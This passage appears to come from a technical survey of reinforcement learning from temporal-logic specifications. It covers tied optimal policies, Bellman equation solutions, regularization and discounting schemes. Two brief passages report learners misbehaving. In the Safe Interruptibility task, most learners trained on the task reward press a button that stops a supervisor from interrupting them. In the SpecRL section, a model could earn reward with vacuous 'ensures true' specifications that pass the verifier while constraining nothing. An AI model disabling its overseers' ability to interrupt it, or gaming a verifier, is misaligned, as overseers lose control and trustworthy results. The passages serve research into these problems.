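Sometimes a task requires the learner to alternate between the tied actions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that starts between two cells, labelled r1 and r2, and must visit both infinitely often. The paper uses a compact type of automaton with a separate accepting set for each label. In the resulting product, the robot is in the same state each time it comes back to the middle, and the two actions there have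 the same expected return. A deterministic policy must always choose the same action, so it visits one cell forever and never the other. Choosing at random would work, but many deep learning methods produce deterministic policies. The paper therefore adds to the product state a record of the accepting sets that the robot has not yet visited in the current round. The middle cell then has different product states before and after a visit to r1, so the policy can choose a different action in each.

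### Several solutions to the Bellman equations

Learners usually compute values from the Bellman equations, which relate the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For reaching a goal without discounting, they are

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The goal has value 1, and states from which the learner can no longer reach it have value 0.

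These equations can have several solutions. Suppose "go" now reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks the robot permanently. The equation for s becomes V(s) = max(V(s), 0.5), and every number from 0.5 to 1 solves it, although the true value is 0.5. Under the false solution V(s) = 0.9, "wait" has a value of 0.9 and "go" has a value of 0.5, so a greedy robot waits forever.

The true probabilities are always the smallest solution of the equations. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the standard way to find them, which is to start with 0 everywhere except at the goal and apply the equations repeatedly. In the example, V(s) goes from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, but if it starts at 1, it stays at 1.

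Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this can happen in Q-learning, a method that updates the value estimates for actions from sampled moves. If all the estimates start at 1, Q-learning cannot lower any of them. Setting the value of the broken state to 0 lets the estimate for "go" fall to 0.5, but the estimate for "wait" stays at 1 because its update uses only the estimates for s itself. They conclude in Remark 1 that learning with a discount factor of 1 may converge to a policy that is not optimal. They instead use discount factors below 1, the usual solution.

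Their method gives the learner a reward of 1 − γ_B in each accepting state, and discounts by γ_B there and by a second factor, γ, everywhere else. Several later papers set γ to 1. A satisfying run then earns exactly (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, however long the gaps between its visits to accepting states. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example of what can go wrong when γ = 1. From the initial state, one action leads to an accepting state that loops forever, and the other leads to a non-accepting state that does the same. The equation for the accepting state is V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V, so its value is 1. The equation for the non-accepting state is V = V, which any number solves. If the learner settles on 2 for that state, it will choose the wrong action.

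The paper also proves that, for a given policy and γ = 1, a solution gives the true values if and only if it assigns 0 to every state in a rejecting component, a region that the policy never leaves and that has no accepting state. In a region that the policy never leaves and that has an accepting state, the equations force every value to be exactly 1. These values are correct but identical, so the learner cannot use them to choose between loops.

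Starting from 0 meets this condition because nothing raises the values in rejecting components. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) proves that repeated updates from 0 then converge exponentially fast to the true values, even with γ = 1. The theorem applies to evaluating a fixed policy. We can use it to calculate that always waiting scores 0 and always going scores 1, but it does not make a greedy choice between "wait" and "go" safe.

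### Forcing progress

Probabilistic model checkers, which are programs that compute such probabilities from a known model, face the same problem. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, report that until about a decade ago the standard method in popular tools produced only lower bounds and had no sound rule for when to stop, so a tool could stop while its answer was still far from the true one. Computing an upper bound as well, starting from 1, and stopping when the two bounds are close can fail because the bounds may never get close. In the example with the risky "go", the lower bound rises to 0.5 while the upper bound stays at 1. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only cause of this failure.

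The remedy is to remove the option of staying. For maximal probabilities, *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes a reduction that merges all end components without an exit into a single failure state and collapses each of the others into its own state. Each collapsed state keeps only the actions that can lead out of the old component, so only "go" remains in the example. The reduction preserves the true values and leaves the Bellman equations with only one solution. Interval iteration, the method that computes both bounds, depends on such a step. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) preprocesses the model so that the smallest and largest solutions coincide.

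Another approach checks for progress directly. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) assigns ranks to states and requires the rank to have a chance of falling. This rules out an optimal strategy that cycles forever without reaching the target.

Learners that do not know the transition probabilities need a similar guarantee. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents an undiscounted version of Q-learning that converges to the true probabilities, provided there are no end components outside the final states. The proof depends on T, the longest expected time any policy can take to reach a final state. When the error is suitably weighted, each exact update multiplies it by at most 1 − 1/T. If "wait" had a 1% chance of ending the run, T would be 100 and the factor 0.99. If waiting can go on forever, T is infinite and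 the factor is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

Chang and Bansal also stress that the values can converge without the policies converging. They use the ban on end components again to show that greedy policies are optimal. The ban is restrictive, since they had to collapse end components in three of their nine benchmark models before training. They started from known models, but a learner in an unknown environment would first have to find the components. Brázdil and colleagues find them statistically, by inferring that a region is probably an end component if a run stays there long enough.

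Collapsing components solves the problem of reaching an accepting component but does not determine what the learner does inside it. The learner needs a separate rule for that, such as moving at random or heading for the nearest accepting state. These rules satisfy the formula equally well, although one may make the learner travel around the component while another keeps it going back and forth between a few states.

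Researchers in automated planning face the same difficulty when they maximize the probability of reaching a goal. In the classical stochastic shortest path problem, the planner instead minimizes the total cost of reaching a goal that it can reach with certainty. If each step has a cost of 1, waiting is strictly worse than moving toward the goal, because it adds a step without bringing the planner any closer. Voloshin and colleagues assume that all costs are positive because a policy could otherwise get stuck in a zero-cost cycle.

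A planner that maximizes only the probability of reaching the goal incurs no penalty for any cycle. Brázdil and colleagues note that many planning algorithms avoid the difficulty by adding a discount factor or by considering only shortest path problems. They credit the FRET method ("find, revise, eliminate traps") with handling the general case, although it gives only a lower bound. Chang and Bansal explain that shortest path theory does not simply carry over to goal probabilities, because the best achievable probability may be below 1 and path length does not affect it.

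## What the learner picks when nothing breaks the tie

Training produces one policy even if many are tied for the best score. Which one it produces depends on the learning algorithm's initial values, its random exploration, the order in which it encounters successes, and any term that keeps the policy close to a reference. The next section covers discounting, which also favours some satisfying policies over others, but does so by giving them different scores.

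### The first success

Random exploration finds short behaviours first. A warehouse robot that moves at random comes straight back from the dock on one trip in three. It goes all the way round the ring before returning on one trip in 15, and it makes the clean ten-step tour once in 768 trips.

Early successes matter because of how learners update their estimates. Suppose a learner has to choose between two routes that both earn a reward of 1. It uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.4, which moves an estimate 40% of the way towards the observed reward after each try. If both estimates start at q, a route's estimate after n tries is

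1 − (1 − q) · 0.6ⁿ.

If q is 0, the route with more tries has the higher estimate, so a greedy learner keeps choosing it. If the learner instead takes the route with the higher estimate 70% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the route it tries first ends up ahead about 91% of the time. If q is 2, the route with fewer tries has the higher estimate, so the learner switches back and forth. If q is 1, the estimates never change, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

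Reward shaping also leaves ties in place but can change which of the tied policies the learner finds. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the general form for discounted rewards, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This preserves the ordering of policies for any potential Φ that is 0 in the states that end an episode. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values include the potential.

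*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this effect in a 25-by-25 grid. If the potential equals the true optimal value of each state, every optimal action has a shaped value of 0 and all other actions have negative values. Learning is then fastest when the estimates start slightly below 0, because the estimate for the first optimal action the learner tries in a state rises above the others. The learner is then unlikely to try any other optimal action there.

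### How an early lead grows

Many learners have no table of action values and instead adjust the policy's probabilities directly, raising those of actions that earned a reward. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) study such a method for training a language model when a program marks each answer right or wrong. When several solutions are correct, the model samples a slightly favoured one more often, so that solution is reinforced more and sampled more still. They find that this concentration comes from how the training updates work, not from the yes-or-no reward. Training can hardly bring back a solution that has become rare, because it seldom appears in the samples.

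Suppose a policy chooses method A with probability 0.3, method B with probability 0.1 and a failing action with probability 0.6. A softmax function computes these probabilities from a numerical score for each action. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. On average, the standard policy-gradient update changes an action's score in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward. That product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B, so A's lead widens. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, A accounts for 96% of the successes, up from 75% at the start. With further training its share approaches 100%, although both methods always earn the same reward.

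*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives a measure that distinguishes this narrowing from ordinary learning. The measure is the effective number of solutions, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over distinct solutions among successful runs. If the policy only learned to succeed more often, by moving probability from the failing action to A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, this number would not change. In the example, it falls from 1.75 to 1.18.

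To measure the narrowing in practice, d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks with many correct solutions, including graph colouring, Python programs and algebra. Their checking programs identify which solution the model gave and whether it was correct. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three methods on five kinds of task, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. Training with one of the methods reduced this to as few as 22. Their remedy stores one example of each correct solution found and trains on all of them equally, so a solution found once counts as much in training as one found a thousand times. This improved both accuracy and variety.

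### Entropy and KL regularization

Designers often add a term that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which in a single state is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

summed over the actions a. It is 0 only if the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities. The learner maximizes its expected return minus τ times the average divergence over the states it visits, where the temperature τ sets the strength of the term. If the reference chooses all actions with equal probability, the term amounts to a bonus for entropy, that is, for acting randomly. Any positive τ makes the best policy unique, but usually at the cost of some reward.

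Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, with finitely many states and actions, the regularized solution converges as τ shrinks to zero to the optimal policy with the smallest average divergence from the reference. The theorem requires that at least one optimal policy has a finite divergence.

This limit can give optimal actions different probabilities. Suppose a robot can enter a left or a right room and then choose between two levers. Both levers open the exit in the left room, but only one does in the right room. The robot can be certain of success in either room, so both doors are optimal. With a uniform reference and no discounting, the limit chooses the left door with probability 2/3, because the robot can act at random in the left room but must depart from the reference in the right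 one. Each of the three successful routes then has probability 1/3. The successful runs of a robot acting at random would have the same proportions.

Jhaveri and colleagues also propose a different way to choose, called the temperature decoupling gambit. The learner computes its action values at a temperature σ but chooses actions at a higher temperature τ, and it lowers both toward zero so that σ/τ also goes to zero. The policy then converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions in each state. With a uniform reference, the robot would choose each door half the time. In their test, a three-state environment with two actions, the ordinary method settled on one of two optimal actions in the first state, while the decoupled method chose both equally often.

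Some algorithms produce the same preference without any added term. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) analyses an idealized natural policy gradient, a method that corrects the ordinary update for how strongly each score affects the policy. The analysis takes the limit of infinitely small steps and assumes a finite environment and an initial policy that gives every action some probability. The policy at time t is then exactly the solution of the regularized problem with temperature 1/t and the initial policy as the reference. Longer training therefore acts like weaker regularization, and the policy converges to the optimal policy closest to the one it started from. In the earlier example, this update raises the probabilities of A and B at the same relative rate, so their ratio stays 3 to 1 and the policy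 ends at 75% A and 25% B, whereas the standard update drives B's share towards zero.

Both sets of theorems assume discounted rewards, but in the warehouse we can directly work out the effect of regularization when the objective is satisfaction probability. The robot that moves at random satisfies GF check with probability 1, and its divergence from a uniform reference is 0. No policy can do better on either measure, so moving at random is the best policy at every positive temperature. With an entropy bonus, the learner would therefore choose the random robot, which inspects about 26 aisles per 100 steps, over both the tour and the shuttle. If the reference were the tour, the learner would choose the tour for the same reason.

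Randomness over tied actions also keeps a robot out of the trap of waiting forever, because "go" always keeps some probability.

A weak penalty may not give these results if the learner cannot represent the policy the theory selects. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a language model trained with a yes-or-no reward and a KL penalty of strength β for departing from the original model, as it was before training. As β goes to zero, the ideal solution approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the original model restricted to valid answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

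Dymetman's toy example has three valid and two invalid answers, and compares two candidate models. The first gives valid answers 93% of the time and closely follows the proportions of the filtered model. The second is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The first scores higher when the penalty is strong, but the second scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, because its gain in validity then outweighs the penalty for its greater divergence. Dymetman argues that, in practice, lowering β therefore pushes models towards a few valid answers. His evidence is this mechanism and a toy experiment, but the claim matches the narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues measured.

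### Runs that score alike and behave differently

Policies for robot control vary between runs in the same way. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 18 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. Their baseline algorithms earned high returns, but policies from different runs chose very different actions. When a simulated cheetah had to run, one policy started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Returns on such tasks are similar but not exactly equal, so these are near-ties.

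The proposed remedy uses entropy regularization to make the runs agree. Each run raises its entropy temperature in states where its two value estimates disagree, which pulls all the runs towards the same uniform policy until their estimates improve. This cut the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude. At the lowest levels of divergence, the stronger of the two algorithms lost roughly 5% of its performance and the other lost more than 10%.

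Policies that score equally well in simulation can perform differently on a real robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that learned to insert a peg into a hole. Some training seeds produced a policy that drops the peg above the hole and grasps it again to turn it. This works in simulation, but it needs precise timing and tends to fail on a real robot. The researchers therefore train several seeds, add noise to the actions and keep the policy that succeeds most often.

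### An audit of learned policies

In the experiments above, the differences lie in gaits, answers and ways of handling a peg. Bacchiani measures whether learned policies differ in how they satisfy a temporal-logic formula. His main test is the grid with the "act" and "reset" cells described earlier, a version of the standard FrozenLake task. The formula is

F goal ∧ G not-hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

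Replacing "reset" with "false" turns the last clause into G not-act. Only one of the two eight-move paths to the goal avoids "act" and so satisfies this stricter formula. That path has a vacuity score of 1 for "reset", and the other has a score of 0.

A high vacuity score could mean that the map offers no alternative. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score that any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In small environments he can find it exactly by trying every plan or solving a series of linear programs. For "reset" in FrozenLake the floor is 0, so the learner can satisfy the formula while making the clause matter.

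The last statistic, excess vacuity, is a learned policy's vacuity score minus the average score of its peers. Its peers are the other learned policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose task return differs from its own by at most 5% of the full range of returns.

Bacchiani trained Q-learning with three rewards, using 50 seeds for each. The task reward does not depend on the formula. The sparse acceptance reward is given only at the end of a run that satisfies the formula. The shaped reward adds rewards for progress on the formula without changing the set of optimal policies.

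| Training reward | Policies in which "reset" played no role | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | 44 of 50 | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task reward only | 28 of 49 | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | 24 of 50 | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Bacchiani reports the means and intervals, and also reports that 44 of the 50 sparse-reward policies had a positive excess. The other counts follow from the means, because a deterministic policy on a deterministic map has a vacuity score of exactly 0 or 1. One policy trained on the task reward did not satisfy the formula, so its score is undefined.

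With the sparse reward, 88% of the policies avoided "act", compared with 48% under shaping, although the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The excess for shaping is negative, but about half of its policies still did not exercise the clause. The comparison groups contain policies from all three rewards, so a positive excess for one reward requires a negative excess for another.

Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a related learning algorithm, to check that the result did not depend on these choices. He does not identify a cause for the difference, but for the sparse reward a plausible one is the order in which the learner finds successful runs. A random run that enters "act" must also find "reset" before it counts as a success, so early successes will tend to be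 runs that avoided "act", and Q-learning then repeats them.

### When the environment or the task reward decides

The other tasks in the audit show that the training reward does not always determine how a policy satisfies its formula. In Taxi, the learner picks up and drops off a passenger, and Bacchiani added a clause requiring a visit to a maintenance location after a maintenance warning. With five seeds for each of the three rewards, no policy ever triggered the warning. Every policy therefore satisfied the clause vacuously, so the clause gives no evidence of a difference between the rewards. In a version of OfficeWorld, where the learner must avoid decorations while making deliveries, a free route around the decorations had the same effect.

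The water tank controller, from earlier research on safe learning, is the opposite case. Its dynamics force it to switch modes, so the clauses about switching mattered in the policies trained on either formula-based reward.

In another version of OfficeWorld, the learner may collect coffee and mail in either order. The formula has one branch for each order, so a policy that always collects coffee first never uses the other branch. All 300 policies satisfied the formula with probability 1 and had the same return. Each branch was vacuous in roughly half of them, and this share did not differ detectably between the three rewards. Each run seems to settle on an order at random early in training.

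A learner with the sparse reward sometimes never reaches the set of tied optimal policies. In a grid task called SGW9, the learner must visit cells of several colours while avoiding bombs and walls. It found a satisfying policy in 28 of 28 seeds with shaping, but in 0 of 28 with the sparse reward, even in checks of up to two million training episodes. It also found none with the task reward. On the larger SGW15 grid, it succeeded in 11 of 11 seeds with shaping and 0 of 11 with either of the other rewards. Until a learner with the sparse reward first succeeds, every attempt returns 0, so it has no signal to follow. Shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, but in these tasks the learner reached that set only with shaping.

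In the Safe Interruptibility task, the task reward favours pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting the robot, but the formula forbids pressing it. Learners given the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds, while those given either formula-based reward avoided it in all 50. Because the two objectives disagree, this task has no tie to study. Bacchiani recommends resolving such a conflict before comparing vacuity scores.

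### Testing whether a clause influenced training

Weakening a clause and retraining may show only how the learner broke a tie. Bacchiani also checked how often simpler problems rule out this test. He took 173 published specifications, 149 from the DeepLTL work and 24 from work on reward machines, another automaton-based way of describing tasks. They contain 4,526 places where he could weaken part of the formula.

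In 3,482 of these places, the screen flagged a collision, where weakening two different parts produces the same formula. It also flagged 1,297 parts as essential to the whole formula, and some places had both problems. Only 631 passed the screen. In his own benchmarks, the default weakening gave no usable test.

A control experiment shows that the training objective can measurably change where learners spend their time. Bacchiani trained one group of learners in FrozenLake to visit "act" and another to avoid it, with 50 seeds each and the sparse reward. No policy can satisfy both objectives with certainty, and both allow the same task return. Every learner met its own objective. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions, was 0.618 between where the two groups spent their time, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for differences between random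 seeds (p = 0.0005).

The evidence that the reward breaks ties rests largely on one task, FrozenLake. It is the only case in the audit where policies matched on both satisfaction and return but differed systematically with the training reward. All the environments are small enough for exact calculation, and the learners store their values in tables. Bacchiani points out that larger systems would need sampled estimates in place of exact floors and matched groups, which would make the results statistical.

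### When the trivial answer wins

Ties and near-ties also matter when the learner writes the specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to add specifications to existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks that the program always meets its specification, but not that the specification is strong enough, so `ensures true`, which requires nothing of the result, passes for any program.

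The training reward has four stages: 0.05 for output that contains Dafny code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong results. For the last stage, the researchers run the program on sample inputs and change the outputs to incorrect ones. For instance, a program that finds the largest number in [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] returns 5, so an accurate specification should reject 100. This stage's reward is proportional to the share of wrong results the specification rejects, and is given only if the verifier accepted the code.

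Without a safeguard, "ensures true" would earn 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50, even though it rules out no wrong results. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues warn that the model could learn to prefer vacuous specifications and then need many updates to find informative ones again. They therefore give zero reward to trivial specifications such as "ensures true" or "requires false", and to answers that change the program or tell the verifier to assume what it should prove.

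If the reward only checked whether the verifier accepted the specification, trivial specifications would earn a higher average reward than accurate ones, rather than tying with them. Both score the same when they pass, but trivial ones always pass and accurate ones often fail. Shuttle trips in the warehouse have a similar advantage if long tours fail slightly more often.

The proportional stage still distinguishes between specifications that have passed verification. Huang and colleagues compared it with a yes-or-no reward for being at least as strong as an existing reference specification. In one example, a method that searches a list for a name, the reference rejected 2 of 8 wrong results. A model trained with the yes-or-no reward produced a specification that rejected 5. This already earned the full reward, so the reward could not favour a stronger one. The model trained with the proportional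 reward produced a specification that rejected all 8.

For a 7-billion-parameter model on test programs outside the training set, the average share of wrong results rejected rose from 18.2% before reinforcement learning to 24.3% afterwards. In a smaller model, removing the proportional stage lowered the share from 22.2% to 19.1%. The experiments did not include a run that removed only the penalty on trivial specifications, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from it.

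## How discounted rewards rank satisfying policies

Learners that turn a formula into rewards usually maximize the discounted sum of those rewards. Such a reward scheme can give different returns to policies that satisfy the formula with the same probability, and so break ties between them, even if the designer chose it only to make learning work.

### A reward at every accepting state

The simplest scheme gives the learner a reward of 1 at each step it spends in an accepting state of the product MDP and 0 otherwise, and it discounts every step by the same factor γ. The learner maximizes

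E[ Σ γ^t · 1(q_t is accepting) ],

where q_t is the automaton state at step t and the sum runs over all steps. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), for a run that is in an accepting state at every step. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives a normalized value between 0 and 1.

In the warehouse, the robot earns a reward only at the panel. If it starts there and repeats a loop of L steps, it earns 1 + γ^L + γ^(2L) + …, so its normalized value is

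(1 − γ) / (1 − γ^L).

With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 0.50 for the shuttle and 0.10 for the tour. Both policies satisfy GF check with probability 1, but the discounted return strongly favours the shuttle.

Raising the discount factor γ does not make the two policies tie again. As γ approaches 1, the normalized value approaches 1/L, the share of time the robot spends at the panel, which is 0.5 for the shuttle and 0.1 for the tour. The discounted value depends on how often the robot visits the panel, whereas GF check requires only infinitely many visits.

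Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, say that an earlier method with a constant discount factor is not technically correct but "usually works and provides good results in practice". A good result here means a policy that satisfies the formula, so a shuttling robot's policy would count.

### Discounting only at accepting visits

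Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, designed a scheme that ignores the time between visits. The reward is still 1 in each accepting state, but the discount applies only when the learner is in one. The learner maximizes

V = E[ Σ Γ_t · 1(q_t is accepting) ], with Γ_t = γ^(number of accepting visits before step t).

The first accepting visit therefore earns 1, the second γ and the third γ², no matter when they happen. A run with infinitely many visits earns 1/(1 − γ), or 1 after normalization. A run with only k visits has a normalized value of 1 − γ^k. The shuttle, the tour and even the fading visitor have a normalized value of 1.

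Voloshin and colleagues prove that the normalized value is close to the satisfaction probability:

|(1 − γ)V − Pr(π ⊨ φ)| ≤ ln(1/γ) · O_π,

where O_π is the average number of accepting visits in the runs that fail. Satisfying runs contribute no error, because each has a value of exactly 1. A failing run should be worth 0 but is worth 1 − γ^k, which is at most k · ln(1/γ). If failing runs make five accepting visits on average and γ is 0.99, the error is at most about 0.05.

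The error can affect which policy the learner prefers. Jackermeier and Abate extend the result to learners that train on many formulas at once. They show that the best policy under eventual discounting falls short of the highest average satisfaction probability by at most 2 ln(1/γ) times the largest value of O_π over all policies.

### Ending the run at random

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues had already found another way to ignore the time between visits. They add a state, t, to the product MDP. Each time the learner takes an accepting transition, the run moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and ends there, and otherwise it continues. The learner's only reward is 1 for reaching t.

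A run that takes k accepting transitions avoids t with probability ζ^k. This probability shrinks to 0 as k grows, so a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty also reaches t with certainty, however rarely it takes accepting transitions. A policy that stops taking them may never reach t. Hahn and colleagues prove that, if ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximizes the probability of reaching t also maximizes the satisfaction probability. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 is enough.

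Their 2020 paper derives two equivalent schemes from this one. In the first, the learner gets a reward of 1 at every accepting transition until the run ends. Its expected total reward is the probability of reaching t divided by 1 − ζ, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the second, the run never ends, and the learner multiplies later rewards by ζ at each accepting transition. This is essentially eventual discounting with ζ in place of γ.

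The three versions differ in how easy they are to learn from. With the reward at t, the learner gets no signal until the end of a run. Rewards at every accepting transition come earlier, but their total varies widely between runs. The discounted version avoids this variation but needs learning software that applies different discounts in different states.

All three versions rank the shuttle and the tour equally, so other parts of the training setup can determine which one is learned. Suppose ζ is 0.99 and the program stops each run after 1,000 steps, counting it as a failure if it has not reached t. The shuttle visits the panel 500 times and reaches t with probability 0.99, while the tour visits it 100 times and reaches t with probability 0.63. A learner that judged policies by these results would prefer the shuttle.

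The software can also choose the policy explicitly. The 2018 paper implements its method in a tool called Mungojerrie, which computes the highest achievable probability for each action and chooses at random among the actions that tie for the maximum. In the warehouse, where all moves tie, Mungojerrie should therefore return the policy that moves the robot at random, which inspects more aisles than the shuttle and fewer than the tour.

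### Two discount factors

A greedy robot may wait forever if nothing discounts the steps between accepting visits. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore discount every step. In accepting states, the discount factor is γ_B and the reward is 1 − γ_B. In all other states, the discount factor is γ. They let both factors approach 1, but require γ to do so much faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. They prove that the value of each policy then approaches its probability of satisfying the task.

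On a loop of L steps with one accepting state, the value V at that state satisfies V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · γ^(L−1) · V. The learner gets the reward, applies γ_B once, and applies γ for each of the other L − 1 steps before it returns. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γ^(L−1)).

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the shuttle has a value of 0.990 and the tour 0.918. Bozkurt and colleagues use a higher γ of 0.99999 in their experiments, which would give 0.999 and 0.991. The gap shrinks as γ approaches 1, but the shuttle has the higher value for every γ below 1.

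They also prove that, above some threshold for γ, the policy with the highest return has the highest possible satisfaction probability. The proof uses the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies. Once every policy's return is within half that difference of its satisfaction probability, a policy with a lower satisfaction probability cannot have the highest return. The proof doesn't determine how returns rank policies with equal probabilities, so a learner can meet the guarantee and still always choose the shuttle over the tour.

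Hahn and colleagues (2020) explain that applying an ordinary discount γ to every step of their discounted scheme is equivalent to using the two-factor scheme with γ_B = ζγ. The smaller factor, γ_B, makes the rewards match the formula, while γ "simply provides contraction", meaning that it makes the errors in the value estimates shrink with each update. In the warehouse, though, γ also determines which satisfying policy is best. It keeps the robot from waiting forever, but it also makes the robot prefer the shuttle.

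This preference can be weak in practice. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9999, a robot that makes one tour and then shuttles forever scores only about 0.0008 less than one that always shuttles. A learner whose estimation errors are larger than this difference could therefore choose the tour at the panel, and its initial values and early experience would again affect its choice.

### Counting accepting visits

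Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, let the reward grow with the number of accepting visits. They add a counter n to the product state. It starts at 0, rises by 1 at each accepting visit and stops at a maximum K. The reward and discount are

- R = R_n and Γ = 1 − R_n on reaching an accepting state,
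- R = 0 and Γ = γ otherwise,

where each R_n is positive and no greater than a limit U, which is at most 1. If γ were 1, any satisfying run would earn exactly 1 in total. Each visit would collect a fraction R_n of what remained to be earned, and infinitely many visits would collect all of it.

The counter is meant for environments where the first accepting states the learner finds are misleading. In one example, a robot can easily enter a row of accepting cells, but the row ends in a dead end where the formula fails. The correct route takes more exploration to find. Rewards start small and grow only if visits to accepting states continue, which makes the dead end less attractive.

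Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that, for some values of U and γ, the policy with the highest return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the task. When K = 0, their scheme is the same as that of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U. So once the counter is full, a loop of L steps is worth U/(1 − (1 − U)γ^(L−1)), measured from an arrival at the accepting state. With their experimental values, U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the shuttle is worth 0.92 and the tour 0.56. The counter widens this gap at the start of a run. In their experiments, the reward usually reaches its full size after ten visits, which would take the shuttle about 20 steps and the tour about 100.

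The paper evaluates trained policies by computing their exact satisfaction probabilities with the model checker PRISM. This is a more direct test than comparing rewards, but it gives the tour and the shuttle the same result.

### Values of the warehouse policies

The next table gives the normalized value of several policies that satisfy GF check with probability 1. The robot starts at the panel. The plain discounting column uses γ = 0.99, and the two-factor column uses γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999.

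| Policy | Aisles inspected per 100 steps | Plain discounting | Two factors | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 90 | 0.10 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss between a tour and a shuttle trip | 75 | 0.17 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Step into a1 and straight back | 50 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Shuttle | 0 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Fading visitor | 0 (in the limit) | 0.08 | 0.545 | 1 |

The formula ranks all satisfying policies equally, but discounting every step favours those with the shortest accepting loop. Discounting happens to help by ranking the fading visitor last, but it also ranks the tour, which the designer wanted, far below the shuttle.

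Discounting rules out the tour, but some policies still tie. The robot can make a two-step loop through d, a1 or a9, and any mixture of the three has the same value. The best policies under either form of every-step discounting therefore inspect between 0 and 50 aisles per 100 steps, so discounting does not distinguish the shuttle from a robot that looks into one aisle.

The shortest loop ranks highest here because each loop passes through one accepting state. In general, plain discounting favours policies that spend more of their time in accepting states, especially early on. A ten-step loop with six accepting states would rank above a two-step loop with one.

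### How discounting ranks other behaviours

For F delivered, the automaton enters its accepting state at the first delivery and stays there. If the first delivery happens at step T, the normalized value is γ^T under both plain discounting and the two-factor scheme. The robot that drives around for a year before delivering the parcel is therefore no longer optimal. A robot that delivers the parcel and then drives away with it is still optimal, because the value depends only on when the first delivery happens.

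For F cleaned ∨ F reported, discounting favours the faster option. If the robot can report a spill in 2 steps or clean it up in 20, plain discounting with γ = 0.99 gives reporting a value of 0.98 and cleaning 0.82.

For G not-b, every state is accepting until b first occurs. Any policy under which b never occurs has a normalized value of 1 under every scheme above, so a robot that patrols safely and one that stands still have the same value.

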